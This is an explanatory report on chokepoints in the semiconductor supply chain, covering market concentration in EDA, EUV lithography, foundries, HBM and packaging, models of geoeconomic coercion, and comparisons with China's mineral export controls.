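# Chokepoints in semiconductor supply chains and how governments use firms to control them

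## How advanced chips are made and which companies make them

A semiconductor chip is a small piece of silicon that carries electronic circuits. The most advanced chips hold billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and run phones, weapons and the data centres behind artificial intelligence (AI). *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites OECD estimates that production can take more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. No country does all of this at home. Companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands specialise in different parts of the work, and some parts have only one or two capable suppliers worldwide. Governments, above all the US government, use those suppliers to influence who gets advanced chips and the machines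 that make them.

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that buyers cannot do without and that one or a few suppliers control. A fab is a factory that makes chips. A foundry is a company that runs fabs to make chips that other companies design, and a toolmaker makes the machines used in fabs. A parent company owns enough of another company, its subsidiary, to control it. Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people, companies and goods. A company normally falls under the jurisdiction of the country where it has its legal home, and its factories abroad also fall under the jurisdiction of the countries where they are located.

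A company and its owner are often based in different countries, so national market shares depend on which country each company is assigned to. ETO, a data project of the Georgetown University research centre CSET, assigns every company to the country where its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) has its headquarters, wherever the factory is. Mattson Technology, for example, is an American company that makes machines that strip chemical residue from wafers. CSET counts its sales as Chinese because the Chinese firm Beijing E-Town bought it in 2016.

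### Designing the chip

Making an AI accelerator, a processor for the huge parallel calculations that train and run AI models, starts with designing it in software. Engineers cannot place billions of transistors by hand, so they use electronic design automation (EDA) programs to lay out the circuits, simulate them and check them for errors. Two American companies, Cadence and Synopsys, lead this market together with Siemens EDA, which belongs to Germany's Siemens. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, forecast 2025 shares of 32 per cent for Cadence, 30 per cent for Synopsys and 13 per cent for Siemens. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts their combined share at over 85 per cent. That figure includes Ansys, a maker of simulation software that Synopsys bought in July 2025, and this may explain part of the difference between the two estimates.

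A new supplier of design software must make its programs work with libraries of ready-made circuit blocks and the fab's own process specifications, as Marciniak explains, and customers have to test the combination before they use it to design an expensive chip. Still, software and designs are easier to pass on and use than machines, which is one reason Lin, in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, thinks chip design will be hard to control over the long run. The same reasoning applies to Arm, a British company with a Japanese owner, which licenses processor designs that other companies build into their chips.

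Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI accelerators. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of market concentration along the AI supply chain, puts the leading firm's share at about 86 per cent. AMD is Nvidia's main direct competitor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design accelerators for their own data centres, and Huawei and Alibaba do so in China. A buyer who switches to a competing chip may have to rewrite software and retrain engineers. Nvidia owns no leading-edge fabs, so like most of its rivals it sends its finished designs to a foundry. The foundry makes the chips using machines that neither it nor Nvidia can build.

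### Lithography and the other machines

A fab builds a chip in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, one machine deposits a film on the wafer and another coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the coating. Etching machines carve the pattern into the film, cleaning machines strip off the remaining photoresist, and polishing machines flatten the surface for the next layer. Inspection machines check for defects along the way.

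Lithography is the hardest of these steps to copy, because the fineness of the pattern depends on the wavelength of the light. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with wavelengths no shorter than 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which a laser produces by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin every second. Almost every material absorbs this light, including lenses and air, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors to reach the wafer. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, puts their price at $150 million to $400 million each.

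DUV machines can still make chips of the "7-nanometre" generation (smaller numbers mean newer generations), and China's largest foundry, SMIC, has reportedly done so. To print such fine patterns with DUV light, a fab makes several passes on the most detailed layers. Below 7 nanometres, this becomes increasingly hard to sustain because costs rise and more chips are defective.

Cost is only part of the reason no other company has built an EUV machine for mass production. TrendForce's *ASML EUV Dominance & China’s Semiconductor Equipment Push* (2025) estimates that the light source, the optics, the photomask (the plate that carries the pattern) and the vacuum environment each took about ten years of research. The machine has over 100,000 parts, and ASML makes only about 15 per cent of them. The German optics company Zeiss supplies the mirrors, which it developed exclusively for ASML, so a rival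 would need another source of comparable mirrors. In 2016 ASML paid €1 billion for 24.9 per cent of the Zeiss subsidiary responsible, Carl Zeiss SMT.

A newcomer would also need customers willing to run immature machines. ASML improves each generation with data from fabs that process millions of wafers, and a newcomer has no such data. Fabs also have reason to stay with one supplier, because each layer of a chip must line up almost perfectly with the layer below, and machines from different makers have slightly different alignment errors. TrendForce argues that mixing suppliers loses more in working chips than it saves on the purchase price.

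Other tools have more than one maker, but not many. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* values the world market for chipmaking equipment at $136.2 billion. ASML's share was $27.5 billion, about a fifth, ahead of Applied Materials (US), Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) and KLA (US). According to CSET, US companies made 61 per cent of sales of deposition tools in 2024, 59 per cent of sales of dry etching tools and 60 per cent of sales of polishing tools.

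Chinese toolmakers have made headway in just these categories. Their share of polishing tools rose from 1.5 per cent in 2022 to almost 11 per cent a year later, nearly all of it from one company, Hwatsing. In atomic layer deposition, which builds films atom by atom for the most advanced chips, their share was less than 1 per cent. An analyst at Isaiah Research told Fortune (2025) that KLA's sales in China were holding up because Chinese fabs had no domestic alternative to its measuring and inspection tools. An advanced fab needs every class of machine, so a country that can make good etching tools but no advanced lithography or inspection tools cannot equip one by itself.

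### Wafers, chemicals and the fab

Chipmakers also depend on suppliers of materials. Five companies supply about 90 per cent of silicon wafers, according to Akimitsu, and the Japanese firms Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO are the major ones. Japanese companies, including JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, are also important suppliers of photoresists. Linde, Air Liquide and Air Products supply high-purity gases. Some of these inputs cost little compared with the finished chip, but a fab cannot switch suppliers quickly. A trace of contamination can ruin a wafer, so the fab tests a new supplier's chemical at length before using it in production.

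Fabricating a chip takes hundreds of steps over several months. An advanced fab costs more than $10 billion, according to *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026). Even a company with the money and the machines can fail if its yield, the proportion of chips on a wafer that work, is too low.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the dominant foundry. Counterpoint Research, a market-research firm, estimates that it had 75 per cent of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6 per cent for South Korea's Samsung and 5 per cent for SMIC. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share at 72.5 per cent in the previous quarter. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, forecasts that TSMC will have 44 per cent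 of a broader market in 2026, one that also includes companies that manufacture chips they design themselves.

All these percentages mix old kinds of chip with new ones, so they understate TSMC's weight in AI, though it is hard to say by how much. Akimitsu gives Taiwan 92 per cent of the most advanced fabrication, but that figure comes from a 2021 study, and competition has changed since. TSMC is not the only company that can make such chips. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Samsung struggles to make enough good ones, and Counterpoint Research still regards better yield on its 2-nanometre process as the key to winning advanced orders. Customers who want TSMC instead have to wait, because demand for AI chips filled all of its capacity in the 3-nanometre and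 the 4- and 5-nanometre generations in the second quarter of 2026.

### Memory, packaging and the data centre

AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor, so that the processor spends less time waiting for data. Three companies make it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* puts SK Hynix of South Korea at 50 per cent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33 and Micron of the United States at 18 (the total is 101 because of rounding). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64 per cent and Samsung 15, so the order among the three can change quickly. Entry from outside looks much slower. The Chinese company CXMT has reached 10 per cent of the market for DRAM, the type of memory chip used in the stacks, but Counterpoint lists no HBM share for it. Making HBM also requires skill in stacking the chips, and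 one defective chip can ruin a whole stack.

Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory into one working chip. TSMC's CoWoS is the most important packaging process for accelerators, and Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of this market at about 90 per cent. That figure may overstate TSMC's position, because CoWoS is TSMC's own technology and defining the market around it makes TSMC look large. ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States and JCET of China also run sizeable packaging businesses, but a packaging company handles several expensive components at a time, and a mistake wastes all of them. TSMC has raised its CoWoS target to 125,000 wafers a month, according to Zeng. More CoWoS capacity will not remove every delay, because each package also sits on a substrate, a layered board that connects it to the rest of the computer. Japan's Ibiden and Shinko Electric are important substrate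 suppliers, and SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (2026) describes substrates as a further bottleneck.

Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then build the packaged chips into servers. Most of the well-known buyers of these servers are American. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 63 per cent of the cloud market, in which companies rent out computing power from their data centres. None of them controls access as ASML does, and a customer who cannot get capacity from one can try the others. By this point, an American-designed accelerator has passed through Taiwanese fabs that use Dutch, Japanese and American machines, and it probably contains Korean memory.

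| Step | Leading firms (home country) | Market share | Period and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Cadence, Synopsys (US); Siemens EDA (German parent) | 32%, 30%, 13% | 2025 forecast, TrendForce |
| AI accelerator design | Nvidia (US) | about 86% | 2025, Akimitsu |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | 2025, TechInsights |
| All wafer-processing machines | Top five toolmakers (Netherlands, US, Japan) | 70% together | 2025, Akimitsu |
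| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO (Japan) and three others | 90% together | 2025, Akimitsu |
| Foundry work, all chips | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); SMIC (China) | 75%, 6%, 5% | Q3 2026, Counterpoint Research |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | 50%, 33%, 18% | Q2 2026, Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC (Taiwan) | about 90% | 2025, Akimitsu |
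| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (US) | 63% together | 2025, Akimitsu |

### Why machines stay tied to their makers

Fabs depend on equipment makers even after buying their machines, because lithography, etching and deposition tools need regular calibration, replacement parts, software updates and repairs. TrendForce doubts that outside repair firms could fully take over this work on high-end machines, which contain precision components and proprietary software. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff inside their customers' fabs, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article on a US bill that would restrict such servicing.

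ASML earned €8.2 billion of its €32.7 billion in 2025 sales from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already had. ASML (2026) reported a higher share for the second quarter of 2026, at €2.8 billion out of €9.3 billion.

Once a finished chip has left the factory, it works without its maker, and middlemen can resell it across borders. A lithography machine, by contrast, needs years of support from its manufacturer. According to The Next Web, this is the reason for controlling equipment, since the manufacturer's government keeps some influence long after the sale. McGuire (2025) argued in testimony to a committee of the US Congress that this influence was being wasted, because tools, components and servicing from allied countries were helping advanced Chinese fabs keep running.

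ChinaTalk reports that some experts think all the affected tools in those fabs could be out of action within a year without help. That is a guess nobody has tested, and fabs that see a ban coming can stockpile spare parts.

### Export licences

An export licence is a government's permission to export a particular item, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a country. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on civilian goods and "dual-use" goods, which have civilian and military uses. BIS specifies which items need a licence for which destinations and uses, and approves or refuses applications. It also keeps the Entity List, which names companies that can receive specified items only under licence. Other governments control exports under their own laws, and the Dutch government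 has blocked sales of EUV machines to China since 2019. Governments can also restrict servicing. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that in 2024 Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said the agency was pressing allies to stop servicing certain key components in China. He saw no point in restricting routine maintenance, which Chinese companies could do themselves.

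## What makes a supplier a chokepoint, and how to measure it

The Dutch government can keep EUV machines out of China because ASML, the only company that makes them, is Dutch. Farrell and Newman (2019) offer a political science theory of this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence*, drawing mainly on examples from banking and the internet. They argue that money, data and goods tend to flow through a few central points, and that a state with authority over one of these points can use it to coerce others.

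### Hubs and the states that control them

In this theory, companies are the points of a network and their business ties are the lines between them. A few companies, the hubs, end up with far more ties than the rest, even if nobody plans it. Newcomers tend to connect to companies that are already well connected, and some services become more useful as more people use them. Companies in the middle of a network also learn more because they deal with so many others, which attracts further partners.

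SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send each other payment instructions, grew in this way. European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they did not want to depend on a rival system from the First National City Bank of New York. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A bank that wanted to leave would have had to persuade the banks it dealt with to leave too.

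Farrell and Newman describe two ways for a state to use a hub. The "chokepoint effect" is the power to deny others access to it or to penalise them for using it. The "panopticon effect" is the power to collect the information that passes through it. (The panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could watch every inmate.)

To gather information through a hub or deny others access to it, a state needs legal or physical authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can give it orders. The United States had authority over the big internet companies, and its laws let it demand their data, but it had no institution that could order them to cut another country off. With SWIFT, which has its headquarters in Belgium, the United States and its allies could both gather data and cut countries off, as long as they agreed.

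Farrell and Newman mention supply chains only in passing, so applying their theory to chips extends it. Much of the theory fits. ASML improves its machines with data from its customers' fabs, which is an example of the learning effect, and export licensing is an institution through which a state can give firms orders. But the chip industry's hubs are in several countries, so a state that wants to deny a rival all advanced chipmaking equipment needs the other countries to cooperate.

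The information effect is harder to see in the chip industry. Foundries receive their customers' finished designs, and the engineers ASML and Tokyo Electron station inside fabs presumably learn a good deal about what happens there. Whether a government gets any of this information depends on what the law allows it to request.

In older theories, a country has economic power if it can threaten to close a large home market, or to stop supplying a particular partner with something irreplaceable. The Netherlands has a small home market, so under the first theory it would have little power over China. The second theory fits better, but it covers only two countries at a time, whereas ASML's position affects every country that wants to make advanced chips. Farrell and Newman exclude commodities that many suppliers sell without any shared infrastructure, because a buyer can go elsewhere.

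Scholars disagree about how long hubs last. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who developed the older theory of interdependence, expected imbalances to shrink as other countries filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman think that hubs reinforce themselves in the short and medium term, though they accept that networks may change later. Their historical example supports both views. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly of the communications behind international trade and planned to use it against its enemies. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless.

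### The concentration index

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the standard measure of how much a few suppliers dominate a market. The economist Albert Hirschman introduced it in 1945, in a book on trade and national power. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) recount in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* that his immediate concern was the economic pressure Germany had put on its neighbours before the Second World War. Competition authorities now use the index to judge mergers.

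It is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with very many tiny suppliers scores close to 0. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, so a score of 2,500 corresponds to four equal firms.

TSMC has about 90 per cent of advanced packaging, which adds 90², or 8,100, points to the score. The remaining 10 per cent could add at most 100 points, if a single company held all of it. Akimitsu leaves such unnamed suppliers out of the sum, so the published scores are slightly low.

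For high-bandwidth memory the published score is 4,174, with about 57 per cent for the leading firm. Shares of 57, 22 and 21 per cent produce exactly this number:

57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

The market has since become more even, though it still has only three suppliers. Counterpoint Research's market share figures for the second quarter of 2026 (50, 33 and 18 per cent) give a score of about 3,900.

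Akimitsu puts the layers of the AI supply chain on this one scale, as of July 2026:

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
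| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800. AI models and cloud computing fall below that line, although they get most of the attention in debates about competition in AI. The score for models is the least reliable in the table. It comes from one day's traffic on OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests to many models, and it excludes requests sent directly to a developer.

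Some important layers have no score because Akimitsu found only the leading share, but squaring the known shares gives a minimum. Nvidia's 86 per cent of AI accelerators alone contributes 7,396 points. In foundry work, the squares of the shares Counterpoint reports for TSMC, Samsung and SMIC in the third quarter of 2026 add up to almost 5,700.

The score also depends on who counts as one supplier. Amazon, Microsoft and Google compete with each other, but all three must obey US law. To measure what a government could withhold, it makes sense to treat each country's firms as a single supplier. Cloud computing then scores at least 3,969 (63²) instead of 1,410. Design software rises to about 4,000, because Cadence and Synopsys are both American, and high-bandwidth memory rises to about 7,200, because SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean. Akimitsu finds an even bigger gap for the development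 of leading AI models. The score, based on the number of models released, was about 490 by developer in 2025 and about 5,500 by country in the first seven months of 2026.

A high score does not prove that a supplier has power. If other firms can enter the market easily, a dominant firm that refuses to sell will soon lose its customers to them. A powerful buyer may dictate terms even to a monopolist. Some firms are large simply because they are better at what they do. The score also depends heavily on how the market is defined, as with CoWoS.

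Akimitsu answers this last objection by arguing that each layer is a single step that buyers cannot avoid. That is convincing for EUV lithography but less so for packaging. Market shares record what buyers chose when they could choose freely, so they don't show what buyers would do if their supplier refused to sell to them.

### How easily buyers can switch

Economists measure how easily buyers can switch suppliers with the elasticity of substitution, s. If one supplier's price rises by 1 per cent relative to another's, buyers reduce their purchases from the first, relative to the second, by about s per cent. A high s means the products are close substitutes.

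A common model assumes that s stays the same however much buyers switch. The buyer's cost per unit is then

P = (a₁p₁^(1−s) + a₂p₂^(1−s) + …)^(1/(1−s))

where each p is a supplier's price and each a is a weight for how useful its product is. Each supplier's share of spending equals its term in the brackets divided by the whole sum. If the buyer loses suppliers who together received a share w of its spending, only 1 − w of the sum is left. For s above 1, unit cost therefore rises by the factor

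(1 − w)^(−1/(s−1))

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, build their measure of a country's economic power on this expression. Two values of s show how it behaves:

| Share of spending lost (w) | Cost factor if s = 5 | Cost factor if s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.19 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.78 | 100 |
| 99% | 3.16 | 10,000 |

Losing half its supply raises a buyer's costs by only 19 per cent if substitutes are good, but quadruples them if substitutes are poor. The very large numbers in the last column mean that, in practice, the buyer would stop producing.

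The last few percentage points of a supplier's market share matter most because a buyer it cuts off has to rely on the remaining suppliers. A rise in share from 50 to 59 per cent shrinks those alternatives by less than a fifth, while a rise from 90 to 99 per cent shrinks them by nine-tenths. Yet in the second case the supplier's contribution to the concentration index rises by only about a fifth, from 8,100 to 9,801 points.

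This also works in reverse, so a small alternative supplier can take away much of a dominant one's power. Clayton and colleagues use an elasticity of 1.78 for financial services, where good alternatives are hard to find, and 6 for other goods and services. If a group of countries controls 90 per cent of the foreign financial services that a country buys and cuts them off, the cost of those services rises about nineteenfold. At 80 per cent, it rises about eightfold. For other goods and services, the increases are 58 and 38 per cent. The elasticities come from earlier studies and are uncertain, especially for finance.

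The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can meet any demand without raising their prices. Chip suppliers often cannot, because the most advanced production lines are already full and a new fab takes years to build. The formula therefore understates the short-run harm from a cut-off.

The formula also applies only to products that can replace each other. It does not cover the loss of a whole class of machine. Losing all etching tools, for example, would stop an advanced fab, however little the fab spends on them.

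Even for a single machine, the answer depends on what counts as a substitute. ASML supplies every EUV machine, so w is 1 and the cost of replacing them with another supplier's EUV machines is infinite. But DUV machines can also make 7-nanometre chips, so losing EUV has a finite cost, which grows as the patterns get finer. ASML's power over a chipmaker therefore depends on which chips the company wants to make.

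The full measure in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* also accounts for buyers switching to domestic products and gives more weight to inputs on which a country spends more. In 2019 data, finance is an important source of US power, while almost all of China's power comes from manufacturing. The main estimates combine all goods and non-financial services into one bundle, so they do not show how much of either country's power comes from chips.

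### Why a cheap input can stop production

An input's share of the final product's cost, θ, also matters. Akimitsu starts from the standard economic result that a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the product's unit cost by θ times 1 per cent. If an input makes up 1 per cent of a chip's cost and the input's price triples, the chip costs only about 2 per cent more to make, even if the maker cannot use less of the input.

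A supplier of such an input can do great damage by refusing to sell it, because no chip can be made without it, but little by charging more. Akimitsu concludes that for the minerals in AI hardware, the danger is losing the supply rather than paying a higher price. The main example is gallium, which makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost and comes almost entirely from China.

The step from almost complete to complete control therefore matters even more when the input is cheap. With s at 5, losing 99 per cent of supply makes the input 3.16 times as expensive. If the input was 1 per cent of the product's cost, this raises the total cost by about 2 per cent, provided the last supplier can expand enough to serve everyone, but losing that supplier too stops production.

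The same reasoning should hold for many of the chemicals and gases fabs use. It fits lithography less well, because EUV machines are so expensive that a fab would notice a higher price as well as a refusal to sell.

### How much a state can demand

A state usually threatens to cut off supply because it wants something. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models what the threatening state, called the hegemon, can get. The target, a foreign company or government, can refuse, so it compares what it would have if it complied and kept its access with what it would have if it refused and lost that access.

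Suppose a company earns 100 with American inputs and 60 without them. To keep them, it will accept demands that cost it up to 40, such as dropping a Chinese supplier. Clayton and colleagues call this maximum the hegemon's "Micro-Power". It is greatest when an input is widely used, adds a lot of value and has poor substitutes. Charging higher prices, which is what market power usually means, is only one way to use it.

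In the model, a hegemon always does best to combine as many threats as it can. A foreign company that might tolerate losing American chips may give in if it would also lose access to dollar payments. Farrell and Newman's theory identifies which states control a hub. The model adds a limit on what those states can demand, because a target will refuse if complying would hurt it more than losing access to the hub.

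The burden a demand places on the target can be very different from the demand's value to the hegemon. "Macro-Power" is the model's term for that value. The paper's example is US pressure on European companies to stop using equipment from the Chinese firm Huawei. A technology becomes more attractive as more companies use it, so each company that gives it up makes it a little less useful for the rest, including companies that the United States could not have pressured directly.

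*The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) examines whether it is better to put pressure on companies or on their government. To stop sales of lithography machines to China, for example, the United States could pressure ASML or the Dutch government. Companies are easier to pressure in one respect, because each considers only its own costs and ignores how giving in affects the others. A government resists more because it considers the whole national industry. But the coercing country can threaten a government through any part of its economy, and that government can give orders to companies over which the coercing country has no leverage.

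The first of these advantages depends on an industry having many small companies, each with little influence on the outcome. ASML is a monopolist and knows well how its decisions affect the market. The model therefore gives less reason to approach ASML directly than to approach companies in such an industry.

All these threats are weaker if the target can find another supplier. As Clayton and colleagues point out, withholding ASML's machines from China works only while China can't buy or build anything close to them. Governments that expect to be threatened have a reason to develop alternatives in advance, even expensive ones. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, a hegemon can therefore end up with more power by committing to use less of it, because other countries then have less reason to leave its network.

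### Mapping the industry from company websites

A market share describes only one step of the supply chain. Finding hubs in Farrell and Newman's sense requires knowing which firms deal with each other, and most companies do not publish lists of their suppliers. Commercial databases are expensive and concentrate on large firms. In *Reconstructing temporal multi-relional firm networks at scale using large language models*, Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026) tried to fill this gap with text from chip companies' websites.

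They began with 21,245 companies from a business database, about 8,500 of which had their own website, and collected versions of these sites from 2015 to 2025 from Common Crawl, a public web archive. They kept pages that linked to another chip company and mentioned business ties. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, then classified about 200,000 pages by whether one company supplied the other, owned it or was its partner, or whether the text was too unclear to tell. The whole job cost about $130 and produced a network of more than 1,300 companies.

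People read 100 of the pages to check the model's results. Of the relationships the model reported, 88 per cent were correct, and it found 70 per cent of the relationships on those pages. The researchers also compared their network with S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database. For companies in both, the network had 1,692 supply links and the database had 3,031. Only 380 links were the same, though this was 2.3 times as many as expected by chance. Köse and colleagues take the low overlap as a sign that their method finds links that the database lacks. But some of the extra links must be mistakes, given the model's error rate, and the network lacks seven-eighths of the links in the database.

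The study measures how central a company is by counting how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. By this measure, Nvidia has become much more central since 2022 and TSMC since 2020, while Intel and Arm have become less so. New ties between American and Chinese companies fell sharply in 2024 and 2025. These trends agree with what is known about the AI boom and the trade conflict. The TSMC result needs some caution because the company's site was missing from the web archive, so the researchers used its press releases and news pages instead.

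The researchers found that companies in most regions became less central during the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, when one would expect bottlenecks to stand out. They have no firm explanation. Companies may have changed what they reported about their partners, or the shortage may have disrupted the usual hierarchy of suppliers.

Many business links never appear on a website. This network has about four links per company, while tax records from countries that collect them for every sale suggest that a typical company has 30 to 50. The network also combines Samsung's Korean operations with its foreign subsidiaries because they share a web address, so it is hard to tell which government has authority over a particular link.

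The bigger problem for finding chokepoints is that every link counts equally. A contract for office equipment counts as much as one for a part that only one supplier can make, so ASML's purchases of EUV mirrors from Zeiss would appear as an ordinary link.

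## How chip chokepoints differ from those in oil and minerals

Oil and minerals have chokepoints too. Before war broke out in 2026, about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas passed through the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow sea passage between Iran and Oman. According to Akimitsu, China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips. It also processes 90 per cent of the rare earths, 17 metals best known for their use in strong magnets. The United States and China have bargained over minerals and chips together, and in late 2025 each suspended some of its export controls in return for the other doing the same. How much leverage such controls give a government depends on what buyers can do once a seller stops selling.

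### What buyers can do when a seller stops selling

Crude oil is the easiest of these goods to replace. Grades differ, but a refinery can usually find a similar one in another country, and a producer that refuses to sell to one customer will normally sell the same barrels to someone else. This makes it hard to confine an oil embargo to its target. When Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States in 1973, other oil went there instead and the price rose for all importers.

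Rare earths are less uniform. A magnet maker that needs dysprosium, which keeps magnets working at high temperatures, cannot use cerium instead. But one producer's dysprosium oxide is as good as another's of the same purity, and a trader can resell it without saying where it came from. The quantities are also small. Akimitsu gives world production of primary gallium in 2025 as 909 tonnes, which 37 lorries could carry at 25 tonnes each. A company can keep several years' supply in a warehouse.

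Only ASML makes EUV machines, and anyone who smuggled one would have to run it without ASML's engineers. A fab can order machines and spare parts before a ban, but the parts wear out.

Finished AI chips fall between minerals and lithography machines in how easily they can be smuggled, though they are closer to minerals such as gallium. *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba 2026) cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced processors into China in 2024. The median estimate was about 140,000, or 6 to 10 per cent of China's AI computing capacity.

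| | Oil through Hormuz | Rare earths | Gallium | EUV machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is scarce | A sea route | Separation and refining plants | Plants that recover it from aluminium ore | Know-how at ASML and its suppliers |
| Are units interchangeable? | Mostly, within a grade | Yes, for the same element and purity | Yes, at the same purity | No other maker |
| Can buyers stockpile? | Yes, on a huge scale | Yes | Yes | Only by buying machines and parts early |
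| Can buyers resell untraced? | Often | Often | Often | Hardly ever |
| Is the seller needed after the sale? | No | No | No | Yes, for years |
| Time to find a substitute | Weeks to months | Years, longest for heavy rare earths | Probably a few years | Probably more than ten years |
| Who can stop supply? | Anyone able to attack the ships | Chinese government | Chinese government | Dutch government, often under US pressure |

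### The rare-earth restrictions of 2010

In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Shipments of rare earths from China to Japan then stalled. The Chinese government denied ordering an embargo, and Japanese customs data show no obvious pattern at the ports where rare earths arrive. The data cannot settle whether there was an embargo, because Japan's imports weighed so little that part of one small ship's cargo, smuggled out of China, could have met a large share of normal demand. Japanese officials and companies believed that China had cut them off and acted on that belief.

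Japanese industry came through without serious harm, although Japan had looked highly exposed. China mined nearly all the world's rare earths, and Japan's magnet and electronics makers were among the biggest customers. China had already cut its export quotas for all foreign buyers that year. Camba reports that prices rose tenfold by some estimates.

One reason was that companies had more material than the trade figures showed. Santoku, a Japanese rare-earth company, had stored a year's supply of grinding waste from magnet production. Recycling it was technically possible but had been unprofitable at earlier prices. During the crisis, Santoku's customers asked it to increase the store to two years' supply rather than use it up, which suggests that part of the demand came from fear of a worse shortage later.

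Manufacturers also learned to use less of the rare earths. Hitachi Metals reduced the dysprosium in its motor magnets. Demand for some rare earths never recovered after supply returned to normal, partly because LED lamps happened to be replacing fluorescent ones that contained yttrium. Akimitsu reports that rare-earth use per unit is now nearly 30 per cent below its 2010 level. *Trade and industrial policy in supply chains*, which combines data on the Chinese restrictions with a model of trade, finds that the restrictions led industries abroad to develop new technology. This response may have been strong enough to leave those industries better off than before.

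High rare earth prices also brought new mines into production. Lynas, an Australian company, expanded, and the Mountain Pass mine in California reopened. The market thus weakened China's hold within a few years, but the return of cheap Chinese supply then pushed prices down and hurt the companies that could have prevented a repeat. Japanese investors had to rescue Lynas, and the owner of Mountain Pass went bankrupt.

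China got the captain back, but the status of the islands did not change. It is unclear how much the embargo contributed to his return, because the two governments were in a wider dispute that Japan had other reasons to end.

Chinese chipmakers can copy some of Japan's methods by stockpiling spare parts and making do with DUV machines. But there is no idle EUV factory that could reopen when prices rise, as an idle mine in California could in Japan's case.

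### China's mineral controls since 2023

China's more recent controls are formal and public. In 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, another metal used in electronics, and in December 2024 it banned their export to the United States. Akimitsu notes that the price of gallium outside China rose sharply. In April 2025 China extended the licence requirement to seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and to magnets that contain them.

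China greatly expanded its export controls in October 2025. The new measures covered more rare earths, certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). They also applied to goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. Officials were to decide case by case whether to allow exports for making the most advanced chips.

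After Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in South Korea, China paused the October measures for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause by two months while the two governments negotiated a longer-lasting trade deal. The pause does not cover the April 2025 licences, which exporters still need.

| Chinese control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium (2023) | In force |
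| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths and related magnets (April 2025) | In force |
| Wider rare-earth, diamond and battery controls (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

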